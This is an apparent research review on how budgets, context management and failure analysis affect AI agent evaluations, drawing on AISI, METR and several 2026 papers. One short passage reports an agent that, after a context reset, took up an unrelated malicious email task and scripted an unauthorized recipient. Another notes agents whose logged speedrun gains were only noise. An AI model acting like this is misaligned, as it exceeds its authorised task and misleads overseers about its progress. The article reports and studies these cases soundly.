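Suppose a short attempt costs $2 and succeeds 40 percent of the time, while a long one costs $6 and succeeds 80 percent of the time. Repeating the short attempt until it succeeds costs $5 on average, while repeating the long one costs $7.50. If the short attempt succeeds only 20 percent of the time, its average cost rises to $10 and the long one is cheaper. The calculation assumes that the user can recognize a correct result. Otherwise, repeated attempts may leave the user with several answers and no good way to choose among them.

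### Budgets and time horizons

The budget also affects how long a task a model appears able to complete. AISI compared the time that tasks take skilled people with the fewest tokens any tested agent needed to solve them. It used 78 of its own hacking exercises and 211 software tasks from METR, and fitted a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^a, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0.

A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI also gives rough examples: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These rise faster than the fitted formula, under which a 40-hour task needs at most 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. The examples are therefore useful only as orders of magnitude.

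A fixed cap lowers some scores more than others because, as the formula shows, it cuts off the longest tasks first and leaves the short ones untouched. About 8 percent of the hacking exercises had no solution below 10 million tokens. The Last Ones would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with less than 30 million tokens.

AISI then estimated 80 percent time horizons at two token budgets, for narrow cybersecurity tasks only. For the strongest models, the horizon was roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. One other recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

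So a budget 20 times as large made the horizon about seven times as long. If running out of tokens were the only obstacle, the fitted formula would predict a horizon at least 20 times as long. Much of the failure at the lower budget therefore came from a shortage of tokens, but the models must also have failed longer tasks for other reasons.

The token cap also affects how fast models appear to improve. Among models released over the past year, the trend in horizons is about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Despite this upward trend, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks.

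METR originally handled this problem by giving models enough tokens for their success rate to level off. This becomes harder as agents keep improving at larger and larger budgets, and METR now lists the lack of a fully specified budget as a limitation of its time horizons. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update on public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

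AISI's 14 hours can't be compared directly with METR's usual horizons, which are for a 50 percent success rate and a different mix of tasks. A long horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can replace a specialist for that many hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human times are closer to those of a new hire or outside contractor who doesn't know the project.

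The same multiple of a horizon can also represent different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models from METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, tasks hardly became harder for the models. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A budget that multiplies one model's horizon by six and another's by seven may help them by quite different amounts.

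The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between people would shift METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Their doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. AISI's comparison of two budgets should be less sensitive to such errors than the horizons are, because it uses the same tasks and human times at both budgets.

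### When people become the cheaper option

A score that keeps rising doesn't settle whether the extra money was well spent. METR's "expenditure horizon" compares an agent with what people achieve for the same price. It is the largest amount x for which

agent's score after spending x ≥ human score after spending x.

People become better value than the agent once the budget exceeds that amount. The measure works only if returns shrink faster for the agent than for people as spending grows, and METR thinks this describes current agents well.

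METR (2026) applied it to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that a 1 percent improvement takes about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. It then ran agents six times, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds. After they had spent more than $10,000, their expenditure horizons were between zero and $3,000.

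At $3,000, an agent with that horizon has matched what people would achieve for the same money, an improvement of 1.2 percent, or about one second. At $10,000, people would be expected to reach 4 percent, and the agent achieves less. It may still be finding improvements, but each one costs more than it would if a person found it.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Their logs showed steady gains, but METR found none when it timed their final programs again. Training times vary a little from run to run, so an agent that tries many versions and keeps the fastest will record improvements by luck. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, although METR judged only about 70 percent of their contributions good enough for the contest's maintainers to accept.

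Computing time for experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost in most runs. METR thinks a better scaffold would lower that cost considerably, but doesn't expect cheaper experiments to change the expenditure horizons dramatically or raise the maximum improvement much.

METR attributes the falling returns to a limit on the kinds of improvement an agent can find. The agent finds these quickly, using little of its budget, and a second run mostly finds them again. Restarts don't help in this case because every attempt misses the same improvements.

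These figures describe models from before summer 2026. The news site The Decoder notes that the study doesn't cover Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends and reaches similar results with 26 percent fewer steps on average, which should lengthen its expenditure horizon.

### Recognizing when more budget will help

More time or more steps does not always improve results much. In *ResearchGym*, a benchmark of AI research tasks, agents did no better with another 12 hours. The office agents in *WorldBench* gained less than two points from 20 extra steps.

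AISI suggests that extra budget helps most where an agent can check its own work and recover from mistakes, for example by running code or testing an attack. This fits the continued gains on the hacking exercises and Terminal-Bench. It also fits the flat results on HealthBench, where agents have no tools for checking their advice. However, even when agents were told how many points they had earned on HealthBench, the larger budget added only about half a point. The explanation fits SWE-Bench Pro less well, since agents can run code there too, yet scores are almost flat beyond the usual budget, perhaps because that budget is already large. It also fits Humanity's Last Exam less well, since agents have no tools there, but scores rose by 8 points without any feedback.

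A more direct sign is the slope of the curve just below the cap. McFadyen and colleagues calculate it as

g = [S(cap) − S(cap / 2)] / log₁₀(2),

in points per tenfold increase in tokens, and treat anything below 1 as a plateau. If doubling the budget to its cap raised the score from 60 to 63 percent, g is 3 / 0.301, or about 10, and the cap is probably too low. By this test, the hacking exercises needed more than 50 million tokens for all ten models that attempted them.

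A flat curve is harder to interpret. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview both plateaued. McFadyen and colleagues think that Sonnet had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the 32 steps. A curve can also flatten because of a turn limit, a timeout or poor handling of the context. The main experiment used only one simple scaffold, so a plateau there doesn't rule out gains with a different scaffold.

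Readers of published scores often can't make even this check. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that report results on these benchmarks, including papers, leaderboards and developers' documentation. Of these, 42 gave no token limit, 47 no time limit and 57 no cap on turns. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to define a minimum informative budget for each test by checking whether more tokens still let a model solve additional tasks.

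## What changes when only the context is managed differently?

The same model often does better when the scaffold gives it a shorter or better-chosen history, so at least some of its earlier failures were not due to a lack of capability. In one comparison that kept the models and search tools fixed, managing the context raised accuracy on hard web questions by 8 to 19 percentage points, though the agents also made 1.7 to 2.7 times as many tool calls. A badly chosen history can give worse results than the full one. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate on one set of tasks ranged from 12 to 80 percent, depending on how the scaffold chose its context.

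### What such a comparison can show

If a researcher changes only the context and the model succeeds more often, a lack of ability can't explain all the original failures. If the model does no better with a shorter history, the cause is less clear, because the model may lack the skill or the scaffold may have removed something it needed.

In practice, other things usually change along with the context:

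- **Extra model calls.** A model that summarizes the run also thinks about it, and the extra thinking may help.
- **Added hints.** A summary that ends with a list of next steps is also a plan. The steering agent described earlier went further and named the exact search to run.
- **Changed tools.** A search tool that returns less text shortens the context, but it also changes what the agent can do.
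- **More work.** An agent with a shorter history often continues for longer, so it uses more of its budget.

The filler experiments by Du and colleagues avoided most of these problems, but they used short questions instead of agent runs. The AISI runs used compaction throughout, so they don't show what compaction contributed.

### Searching and reading as separate steps

In *Lost in the Maze*, Yen, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined why agents fail on BrowseComp, the test of hard-to-find facts. They found that two common scaffolds ran out of different resources.

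The first, ReAct, had a single search tool that returned the ten best results and up to 10,000 characters from each page. At a typical four characters per token, that is up to 25,000 tokens per search, so eight searches could fill a 200,000-token window. When the context overflowed, the scaffold made the model answer without tools.

The second, Search-o1, has a model summarize each batch of search results before they enter the context. This leaves room for many more searches, and almost all of its failures came instead from reaching the limit on tool use. Raising that limit adds a lot of work, because the scaffold still downloads every page in the results, including the irrelevant ones.

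Yen and colleagues built a scaffold called SLIM that addresses both problems:

1. A search returns only titles, addresses and short snippets.
2. The agent chooses which page to open, and a second tool returns the passage most relevant to its query.
3. After a fixed number of turns, the scaffold compacts the whole history, with the agent's own model writing the summary.

With OpenAI's o3, SLIM answered 56 percent of the BrowseComp questions correctly, compared with 48 percent for Search-o1 at a similar cost. It made four to six times fewer tool calls than the other open-source scaffolds. On Humanity's Last Exam, it scored 33 percent, six points above the best of those scaffolds.

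The open-weight models gained too, but not always at a lower cost. These are the BrowseComp results, with the average tool calls and cost per question:

| Model | Search-o1 | SLIM | Tool calls, Search-o1 → SLIM | Cost in cents, Search-o1 → SLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 7.7% | 17.3% | 155 → 52 | 15.9 → 4.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.0% | 20.0% | 46 → 71 | 4.4 → 12.5 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B | 14.3% | 19.7% | 70 → 62 | 11.1 → 8.3 |

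GPT-OSS-120B had the largest gain, but it also spent nearly three times as much per question, so part of the gain may come from searching longer. More searching can't explain GLM-4.7 Flash's gain, since it made a third as many calls.

Yen and colleagues also looked at how the o3 runs failed. Excluding abstentions, 19 percent of SLIM's wrong answers contained statements that nothing in the run supported, compared with 47 percent of Search-o1's. But SLIM also abstained more often, in 28 percent of all runs compared with 4 percent for Search-o1.

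In 31 percent of SLIM's runs, the correct answer appeared in a tool result but the agent did not use it. Since 44 percent of its runs failed, the agent had apparently come across the answer in about 70 percent of its failures. It may not have recognized the answer, or a summary may have left it out.

SLIM changes the tools, the summaries and the number of turns together. Its results show that a different scaffold can make the same model perform much better, but not how much of the gain comes from managing the context differently.

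### Search agents that give up early

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of context management. The agents already had separate tools for searching and reading, and the researchers kept these the same when they changed how the scaffold handled the history.

They first sorted runs by how each one ended. A judge model classified each ending from the agent's answer and final reasoning, and its labels matched those of human annotators in 98.7 percent of 300 cases. It marked an ending as inconclusive if the agent reported that it could not solve the problem, or if it gave a wrong answer and reported unresolved doubts.

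With its full history in context, Qwen3.5-397B answered 35 percent of a sample of BrowseComp questions correctly, and 53 percent of its runs ended inconclusively. No run reached the 100-turn limit or filled the context window, and runs averaged only 22 tool calls. Inconclusive endings were also common among failures on questions the model was clearly able to answer, since it got them right in at least four of five attempts.

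Next, the judge labeled each step by whether the agent was struggling, meaning it was repeating failed attempts or making no progress. Among GLM-4.7's runs of similar length, those with more struggling generally ended inconclusively more often. This alone doesn't show that a record of failure makes an agent give up, because hard questions lead to both failed searches and giving up.

Two interventions give better evidence. Telling GLM-4.7 to continue searching, up to twice per run, lowered its share of inconclusive endings on BrowseComp from 58.2 to 57.8 percent. Shortening its history lowered the share to between 0.2 and 39 percent, depending on the method. The table shows some of the methods:

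| What happens to the history | Qwen3.5 correct | Tool calls | Inconclusive | No answer | GLM-4.7 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.0% | 22 | 53.4% | 0.0% | 33.8% |
| Summary at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 58 | 2.4% | 38.0% | 49.0% |
| Old tool results deleted at 32,000 tokens | 44.6% | 41 | 19.4% | 17.0% | 46.0% |
| Only the last three turns kept in full | 43.8% | 41 | 33.8% | 4.2% | 42.0% |
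| Last three turns kept, plus summaries | 48.2% | 47 | 16.2% | 17.6% | 44.6% |
| Subtasks in separate contexts | 54.0% | 57 | 6.4% | 30.4% | 44.0% |

With summaries, Qwen3.5 almost never gave up, but most of the runs that continued as a result did not reach an answer. Inconclusive endings fell by 51 percentage points, while correct answers rose by 12 points and runs without an answer rose by 38. Some of those runs might have succeeded with more than 100 turns. Others may have involved questions beyond the model's ability, and leaving 50 failed searches out of a summary removes a good reason to stop.

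Summarizing more often has the same mixed effect. When Xia and colleagues lowered the threshold for summarizing from 64,000 tokens to 32,000, Qwen3.5's tool calls rose from 42 to 58 per question, but its accuracy rose by 1.6 points, which is within the variation between repeated runs.

The agents with shorter histories did more work, so a fair comparison needs an agent that spends the same number of tool calls on independent attempts. Xia and colleagues ran this comparison, discarding attempts that gave up or expressed doubt and taking a majority vote over the rest. On both versions of BrowseComp, the best context method did better for the same number of calls. On the third benchmark, xbench-DeepSearch, where agents gave up less often, independent attempts with the full history did as well or better. Extra work alone therefore doesn't explain the gains on BrowseComp, but it may explain those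 on xbench-DeepSearch.

### Separate contexts for subtasks

The last method in the table uses subagents. The main agent gives a subtask to a fresh copy of the model, which works in its own context and returns only the result. This lowers the peak context, the most text the model has to read in any single call.

Suppose a main agent has 40,000 tokens of history and three subtasks left, each of which needs 30,000 tokens of work. If it does all the work in its own context, that context peaks at 130,000 tokens. If it instead gives each subtask to a subagent with a 5,000-token briefing and receives a 1,000-token answer, the main context peaks at 58,000 tokens and each subagent's at 35,000. Together, these contexts hold 163,000 tokens, about a quarter more than the single context, because each briefing and answer appears in both the main context and a subagent's. If models reason worse over long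 contexts, the lower peak can be worth the extra text.

Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Subagents vs Agent Skills*, tested this with skill packages, folders of instructions and scripts for particular kinds of work. In one condition, the main agent loaded the instructions into its own context and followed them, and in the other, a subagent did.

With skill packages written by people, loading the instructions into the main context worked as well as using subagents, or better, for every model. Most of those packages did not specify what information the skill needs or what it should return. When the researchers generated new packages that did, subagents performed better, with the largest gains for smaller models. Their advantage also held up better when the researchers filled the context with descriptions of irrelevant tools.

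The new packages came from GPT-5.3 Codex's successful runs on the same benchmark, so they contain strong hints about how to solve the tasks. Both conditions used the same packages, so the hints don't undermine the comparison between them. But the test covers only the 64 of 87 tasks for which the researchers could generate packages, and users rarely have instructions drawn from earlier successes at the same task.

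Subagents lowered the peak context on more than 80 percent of tasks for the stronger models, including GPT-5.3 Codex and Kimi K2.6, but used substantially more tokens in total. For weaker models, the peak was sometimes lower without subagents. Piriyakulkij and colleagues attribute this to runs that ended too early for the context to grow, so a low peak is a good sign only if the agent also finished the work.

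Delegation can also fail in ways that a single context avoids. The main agent may choose an unsuitable subagent or leave out relevant information, which the subagent can't look up in the main history. A subagent that follows one package also can't combine it with knowledge from another.

This may explain why subagents were the best method for Qwen3.5 in the search tests but among the worst for GLM-4.7. In those tests, the main agent had to decide for itself what to delegate and how to describe it. Xia and colleagues conclude that stronger agents should use subagents and weaker ones should use trimming and summaries, and another model followed the same pattern. However, with full histories, Qwen3.5 averaged only 2.6 points more than GLM-4.7 across the three benchmarks, so something other than general strength may explain the difference. A weaker model might also benefit from subagents if it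 had clear instructions about what to pass on.

### Learning what to keep

Summarizing requires guessing which details will matter later. *CarryOn* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by keeping the original records outside the context and choosing at every step which ones to include.

In one of their examples, an agent has to pay seven coworkers $20 each. It finds their account records at step 9, then discovers that the balance is too low and has to refill it. By the time it makes the payments at step 33, the records are far back in the history. A summary might include the fact that the agent found seven coworkers but leave out the account identifiers it needs to pay them.

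CarryOn divides the information in two. The acting model maintains a short note on what it has done, what remains and what comes next. A separate selector, based on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, chooses fragments of earlier tool results, such as individual account records. It gives each fragment two scores:

- a relevance score r, which determines the order in which fragments fill a fixed amount of space
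- a probability p that the next action will use the fragment

The scaffold also adds any fragment whose p reaches a threshold, even if this exceeds the space limit. Fragments it leaves out remain in the archive and can return later.

The selector learns from successful runs on each benchmark's training tasks. If a later action used a piece of evidence, or if notes written by Claude Sonnet 5 cited it, that piece is a positive example. Other pieces from the same point in the run are negative examples. For each pair, training reduces the loss

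ln(1 + exp(γ + r⁻ − r⁺)),

where r⁺ is the score of the useful piece, r⁻ is the score of the other one, and γ is the margin by which the first should lead. With γ = 1, scores of 3 for the useful piece and 1 for the other give a loss of 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 3.05, which pushes the selector to change them.

Li and colleagues compared CarryOn with other methods on 168 AppWorld tasks, which involve everyday apps:

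| Context method | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 43.5% | 65.5% | 53.6% |
| Retrieval | 11.9% | 44.0% | 28.6% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 21.4% | 44.6% | 41.7% |
| ACON | 70.2% | 53.0% | 48.8% |
| SWE-Pruner | 79.2% | 68.5% | 69.0% |
| CarryOn | 79.8% | 84.5% | 72.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 solved 61 more tasks with CarryOn than with its full history. Some of the full-history runs may have overflowed the context window, since the cost figures include prompts that exceeded the limit. If so, part of the gain comes from fitting into the window, not from better reasoning.

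The selector gives the model limited hints, because it has learned from successful runs which records tend to matter but can only show text from the current run. The progress note is a second change, because it makes the model keep a plan, and success fell when the researchers removed it. CarryOn makes no extra calls to a large model to manage the context, which rules out a common confound.

Across three benchmarks and three models, CarryOn averaged 75.7 percent, compared with 69.0 percent for SWE-Pruner and 62.4 percent for the full history. With Qwen on office tasks, however, it only matched the full history, at 66.3 percent, although it used less than half the resources per success. With Qwen on AppWorld, it solved many more tasks but used 63 percent more resources per success, measured as an average of relative calls and tokens.

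### When a needed fact disappears

Shortening the context can hurt performance. On AppWorld, all three models did worse with retrieval or LLMLingua-2 than with the full history. Mittal's experiments with shortened histories pointed the same way.

Missing information can also waste steps without causing a failure. *Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026), which describes a different system with the same name, tested an agent on 40 desktop tasks with the record of its progress hidden. Agent calls rose by 23.8 percent and cost by 22.3 percent because the agent had to recover or redo earlier results.

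How much a summary must preserve depends on where progress is stored. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) found that continuing after compaction became harder at later stages of search tasks but more robust at later stages of coding tasks. A coding agent's edits remain on disk, while a search agent's findings exist only in its context. In the invented web-shop run, a correct edit to pricing.py would survive any summary. But if the summary left out the discovery that the date warning has nothing to do with prices, the agent might investigate the warning again.

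An agent may also lose the task itself. Zava (2026), in *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks*, quotes an OpenAI report from October 2026 about an agent whose context was reset partway through a task. The agent took up an unrelated, malicious email task and wrote scripts to add an unauthorized recipient to a message, but never ran them. Zava recommends that the scaffold reload the task and the agent's permissions before letting the agent use another tool.

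A full restart discards useful work as well as mistakes. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) reset the environment once during long data-analysis tasks and found that this helped where the agent had been doing badly and hurt where it had been doing well. Chance could produce some of this pattern, because the paper grouped tasks by their accuracy without a reset. A task that scored unusually low in one set of runs will tend to score higher in the next, even without a reset.

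### Agents that carry on from task to task

Most benchmarks give an agent a fresh start for each task, but many users keep one session open for days. According to *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026), Froger and colleagues studied this in *No Reset* (2026) by turning the benchmarks GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro into sequences of tasks in which the conversation, memory, files and earlier actions carried over. Agents became less reliable than their scores on separate tasks suggested.

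Voss also reports that training on whole sequences made agents more reliable, including on kinds of tasks that weren't in the training, but doesn't give the size of either effect. Files and past actions persisted along with the conversation, so the decline can't be attributed to the context alone. For example, an agent may fail the fifth task because it damaged a file during the second.

*Experience Rot* (2026) separates the effect of old information from that of outdated information. Agents performed a final task after one, three or ten similar tasks in the same conversation. When the earlier tasks were still valid examples, success stayed between 97 and 100 percent. When they showed an outdated way of doing the task, success fell from 46 percent after one such task to 33 percent after three and 26 percent after ten. Adding earlier tasks therefore did harm only when they taught the agent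 something wrong.

Clearing the conversation would remove the bad examples, but any that the agent had copied into its notes would remain. In the same experiments, 60 to 73 percent of the agents' memory files contained the outdated usage. Clearing everything also causes failures, because some requests refer to earlier ones, such as a request to invite "my review panel". Without the earlier task, agents completed only 3 to 10 percent of such requests.

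Carrying experience forward can also save time. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) found that research agents benefited most from a persistent workspace when their budget was small. With more time, agents that started fresh partly caught up. Agents with a persistent workspace sometimes applied an earlier lesson too broadly and tried only approaches that did not suit the new task.

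### Which repairs still help recent models?

Of the methods tested on AppWorld, only SWE-Pruner and CarryOn did better than keeping the full history for all three models. They were one task apart with Claude Sonnet 5, so CarryOn's more elaborate design made little difference for that model. ACON raised Claude's success rate by 27 points but lowered Qwen's and Gemma's. ACON adjusts its summarizing instructions to a particular model, and Li and colleagues had used Claude for this. A method that works for one model may therefore need retuning for another.

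The type of task matters too. On 40 customer-support tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 80 percent of the time with LLMLingua-2 and 75 percent with CarryOn, even though LLMLingua-2 had halved Claude's success rate on AppWorld. The difference on the support tasks is only two tasks and may be chance, but the drop on AppWorld is too large to be chance.

Stronger agents seem to need less compression of their context. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) trained a separate model to edit agents' histories while leaving the agents themselves unchanged. Agents that did better on their own benefited from keeping more of the original text, while weaker ones needed heavier compression. An editor trained for one agent worked best with others of similar ability.

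Adding a second model to manage memory can hurt performance if that model isn't trained for the task. The Decoder's *Meta AI uses a second AI agent as a memory coach* describes an experiment in which Qwen3.5-27B managed the memory of a much larger model. Before training, it made the larger model perform worse. Training the smaller model on examples recovered the loss, and reinforcement learning then improved its decisions about when to recall stored information.

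A fresh context may also keep agents active for longer. *Humanize MLE Agents* (2026) had two agents take turns on machine-learning projects, with a shared workspace and a reset context at each handoff. Late in a project, these agents wrote 86 percent as much per response as at the start, compared with 61 percent for agents working alone. But longer responses are not necessarily better, and a different model took over at every reset, so the new context may not explain the difference.

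The evidence on giving up is the hardest to apply to leading commercial models. Xia and colleagues excluded models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 because their providers usually encrypt the reasoning, and the judge needed to read it to tell a confident answer from a doubtful one.

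## How can drift be told apart from a lack of capability?

The transcript of a failed run rarely shows whether the model lost track or lacked the capability. Researchers can test this by changing one condition, such as the context or the budget, and checking whether the same model then succeeds. In *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026), raising the budget or discouraging agents from giving up turned only 10 to 15 percent of failed runs into successes. The paper did not test a clean context, so the remaining failures could reflect either drift or a lack of capability.

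### Five tests

The table lists five changes and how each should affect the success rate if the failure had only one of the three causes. These predictions follow from the definitions of the causes.

| Change | If the agent drifted | If the budget was too small | If the model lacks the skill | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart from the same state with a clean context | Rises | Stays about the same | Stays near zero | The new context may contain a hint or lack a needed fact |
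| Supply the missing plan or fact | Rises, even if the history already contained it | Rises only if it saves steps | Stays near zero | The added text may do the hardest part of the task |
| Raise the budget | Rises little, because the agent continues on the same branch | Rises | Stays near zero | The run may hit a different limit |
| Forbid giving up | Rises if the agent stopped by mistake | Stays the same, because the agent never chose to stop | Stays near zero | The instruction may reveal that the answer was wrong |
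| Take independent attempts | Rises, because some attempts avoid the wrong branch | Stays low, because most attempts hit the same limit | Stays near zero | A few attempts may succeed by luck |

Raising the budget is the clearest test of whether it was too small. If a larger budget doesn't help, the cause could be drift or a lack of skill, and giving the agent a clean context is a better way to tell those two apart. The agent should have the same number of remaining steps with the clean context as with the original one, because a shorter context also makes a token budget last longer.

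### Why the tests need an unchanged rerun

A failed run may succeed when repeated unchanged. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured how often this happens. Its agents were small models working in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they paid refunds, handled product recalls and recorded damaged stock. The main test used 62 failures on tasks that the agent had failed in at least two of three attempts.

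For each failure, another model read the whole run and chose one step and one replacement action. A program restored the shop to its state before that step, carried out the new action, and let the original agent continue five times. It then did the same with the agent's original action. The score is

repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action.

The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points. But when the program picked a step at random and repeated the original action, 27.7 percent of the continuations succeeded. Without this control, a useless change could appear to rescue more than a quarter of the runs. The success rate of the original action depends on the step, and was only about 4.5 percent at the steps Grok chose.

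One agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries but sent an incomplete email. When a model replaced the email, four or five of the five continuations succeeded, compared with one when the original email was kept. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund one step earlier, and every continuation failed. Three of five succeeded with the original refund, so the change was harmful.

A successful repair shows that the agent could do everything after the changed step, but not that it could have chosen the new action itself, since another model supplied it. The most informative repairs only made the agent read something it had skipped, and these raised success by 41 points on average.

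Tasks with images show the difference between missing information and missing skill. In 17 of the 33 failures on these tasks, the agent never opened an image. Repairs raised success by an average of 50 points in those runs, compared with 28 points where the agent had looked at the images. Some of the agents that looked may have been unable to use what they saw.

Five of the 62 failures could not be repaired by any model. This is only weak evidence that the agents lacked the skill, because each repair could change just one action. Canale and Soulis also excluded runs that reached the step limit, so their results don't cover budgets that are too small.

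### Changing only the history

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames a failure on an agent's history should test that claim by freezing a run partway through, changing only the history the agent sees, and letting it continue. A label based on a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. Such experiments are rare. When two language-model coders classified 41 papers on agent failures for the study, one found a single paper that restored an intermediate state and continued the same agent, and the other found three.

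They describe four ways to change the history:

- correct the errors in it
- attribute the same text to a different source, such as a tool instead of the model
- replace it with neutral text of the same length
- insert an error, an outdated fact or a summary

Changing the apparent source of a claim can show that a model has a skill it isn't using. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues that presented a false claim in identical words, either as the model's own thought or as text from a user, a tool or memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claim differed by 23 to 93 points depending on the source, so the models could evidently recognize many of the errors they had let pass.

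A mistake can remain in the agent's files after the researcher removes it from the history. In ChainSWE, a test of software maintenance, agents fixed 58.9 percent of bugs when they started each one with a correct copy of the project, but only 36.5 percent when they inherited the results of earlier repairs. Cleaning the history measures only the effect of what the agent reads there, so to measure the full effect of an error, the researcher has to restart from before it happened or repair the files too.

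Restoring a state exactly can also be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states in an environment where tool calls sometimes failed at random. Five copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when 5 percent of calls failed, and in 20 when 20 percent failed. The saved data left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed, and saving it removed the differences.

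The divergences never changed the final result, but a fixed program chose the actions and retried failed calls. A language model might react differently to an unexpected tool failure.

A version of the test that needs less compute compares only the model's next action. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system that holds the run fixed up to a certain point, edits the context, and samples the next action several times with both the original and the edited context. This avoids rerunning the task, but a better next action doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish it.

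It also helps to know whether an error has already ruined the run. *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026) compares continuing after an error with undoing it, using the same remaining budget for both:

| Success after continuing | Success after undoing the error | Label |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | Any | Recoverable |
| At most 25% | At least 50% | Irreversible but avoidable |
| Any other combination | Any other combination | Ambiguous |

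A separate teacher model carries out both sets of continuations, so the labels show whether the teacher could still save the run, but not whether the original agent could have.

### Repairs matched to how the run ended

Benkraouda and colleagues tested agents on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles. In each puzzle, the agent receives a program, usually without its source code, and has to work out how it functions to recover hidden text. Nine models from the Claude and GPT-5 families produced 852 failed runs. Half of these used up their money budget, 25 percent ended when the agent gave up, and 19 percent reached a cap on planning rounds. Tool errors and timeouts ended the rest.

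Failed runs ended very differently depending on the model. Codex (an OpenAI coding model, not the scaffold of the same name) gave up in 98 percent of its failed runs, while Claude Opus 4.7 ran out of money in 85 percent of its failed runs.

Benkraouda and colleagues then tried to rescue failures by three of the models with changes aimed at how the runs had ended, such as more money for runs that had exhausted their budget. The numbers of solved puzzles follow from the published rates:

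| Change | Failures of the matching kind | Solved after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Codex: told to persist | 47 | 7 (15%) |
| Codex: told to persist and not to give up | 41 | 4 (10%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7: $5 instead of $3 | 28 | 4 (14%) |
| GPT-5: $5 instead of $3 | 29 | 3 (10%) |
| GPT-5: 50 planning rounds instead of 30 | 9 | 1 (11%) |

They conclude that the other failures point to limited competence rather than limited resources. The stages the agents reached give this some support. On the harder set of puzzles, agents were equally likely to understand the program's control flow in solved and unsolved runs (54 percent each), but they recognized its main algorithm in 76 percent of solved runs and 46 percent of unsolved ones.

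The low rescue rates are weaker evidence, because the budget rose only from $3 to $5, compared with tenfold increases in the AISI experiments. Many of the runs that still failed also hit a different limit. When Codex stopped giving up, it reached the cap on planning rounds, so the test did not show what it could do if it persisted and had more rounds.

A larger problem is that drift and a lack of capability would produce the same result here. An agent that keeps returning to a useless branch won't benefit much from more money, and neither will one that can't understand the program. Failed runs repeated commands and reanalyzed the whole program more often than successful ones, which fits both explanations. Restarting these agents with a clean context and a list of their findings would help tell the two apart.

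Changing the prompt had a larger effect on one model. The ReAct prompt, which makes an agent alternate between written reasoning and actions, raised GPT-5.4's success rate on the harder puzzles from 34 to 46 percent, a net gain equal to about 18 percent of its original failures. Across the four models tested with this prompt, agents reanalyzed the program about a third as often. Some of GPT-5.4's failures may therefore have come from how it worked rather than from an inability to understand the programs.

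Each model made only one attempt per puzzle in each setting, so all of these results include an unknown amount of luck. Some of the rescued puzzles might have been solved on a second try with nothing changed. The samples are also small. For Opus, four successes in 28 are compatible with a true rescue rate of about 6 to 32 percent.

### Missing tools and poor planning

In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate missing abilities from failures of planning and memory in agents that look for security weaknesses in computer systems. Two researchers read 200 failed runs, 40 from each of five agent systems, and sorted them into two types.

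They call 42 percent of the failures "capability gaps". In these runs, the agent described a suitable approach but lacked a tool, used it incorrectly, misread its output or lacked specialist knowledge. The other 58 percent are "complexity barriers", in which the agent had already used its tools successfully but handled the larger task badly:

| Problem | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Forgot information it had found | 18% |
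| Committed to one approach too early | 16% |
| Balanced exploring and acting badly | 12% |
| Completed separate stages but failed to connect them | 12% |

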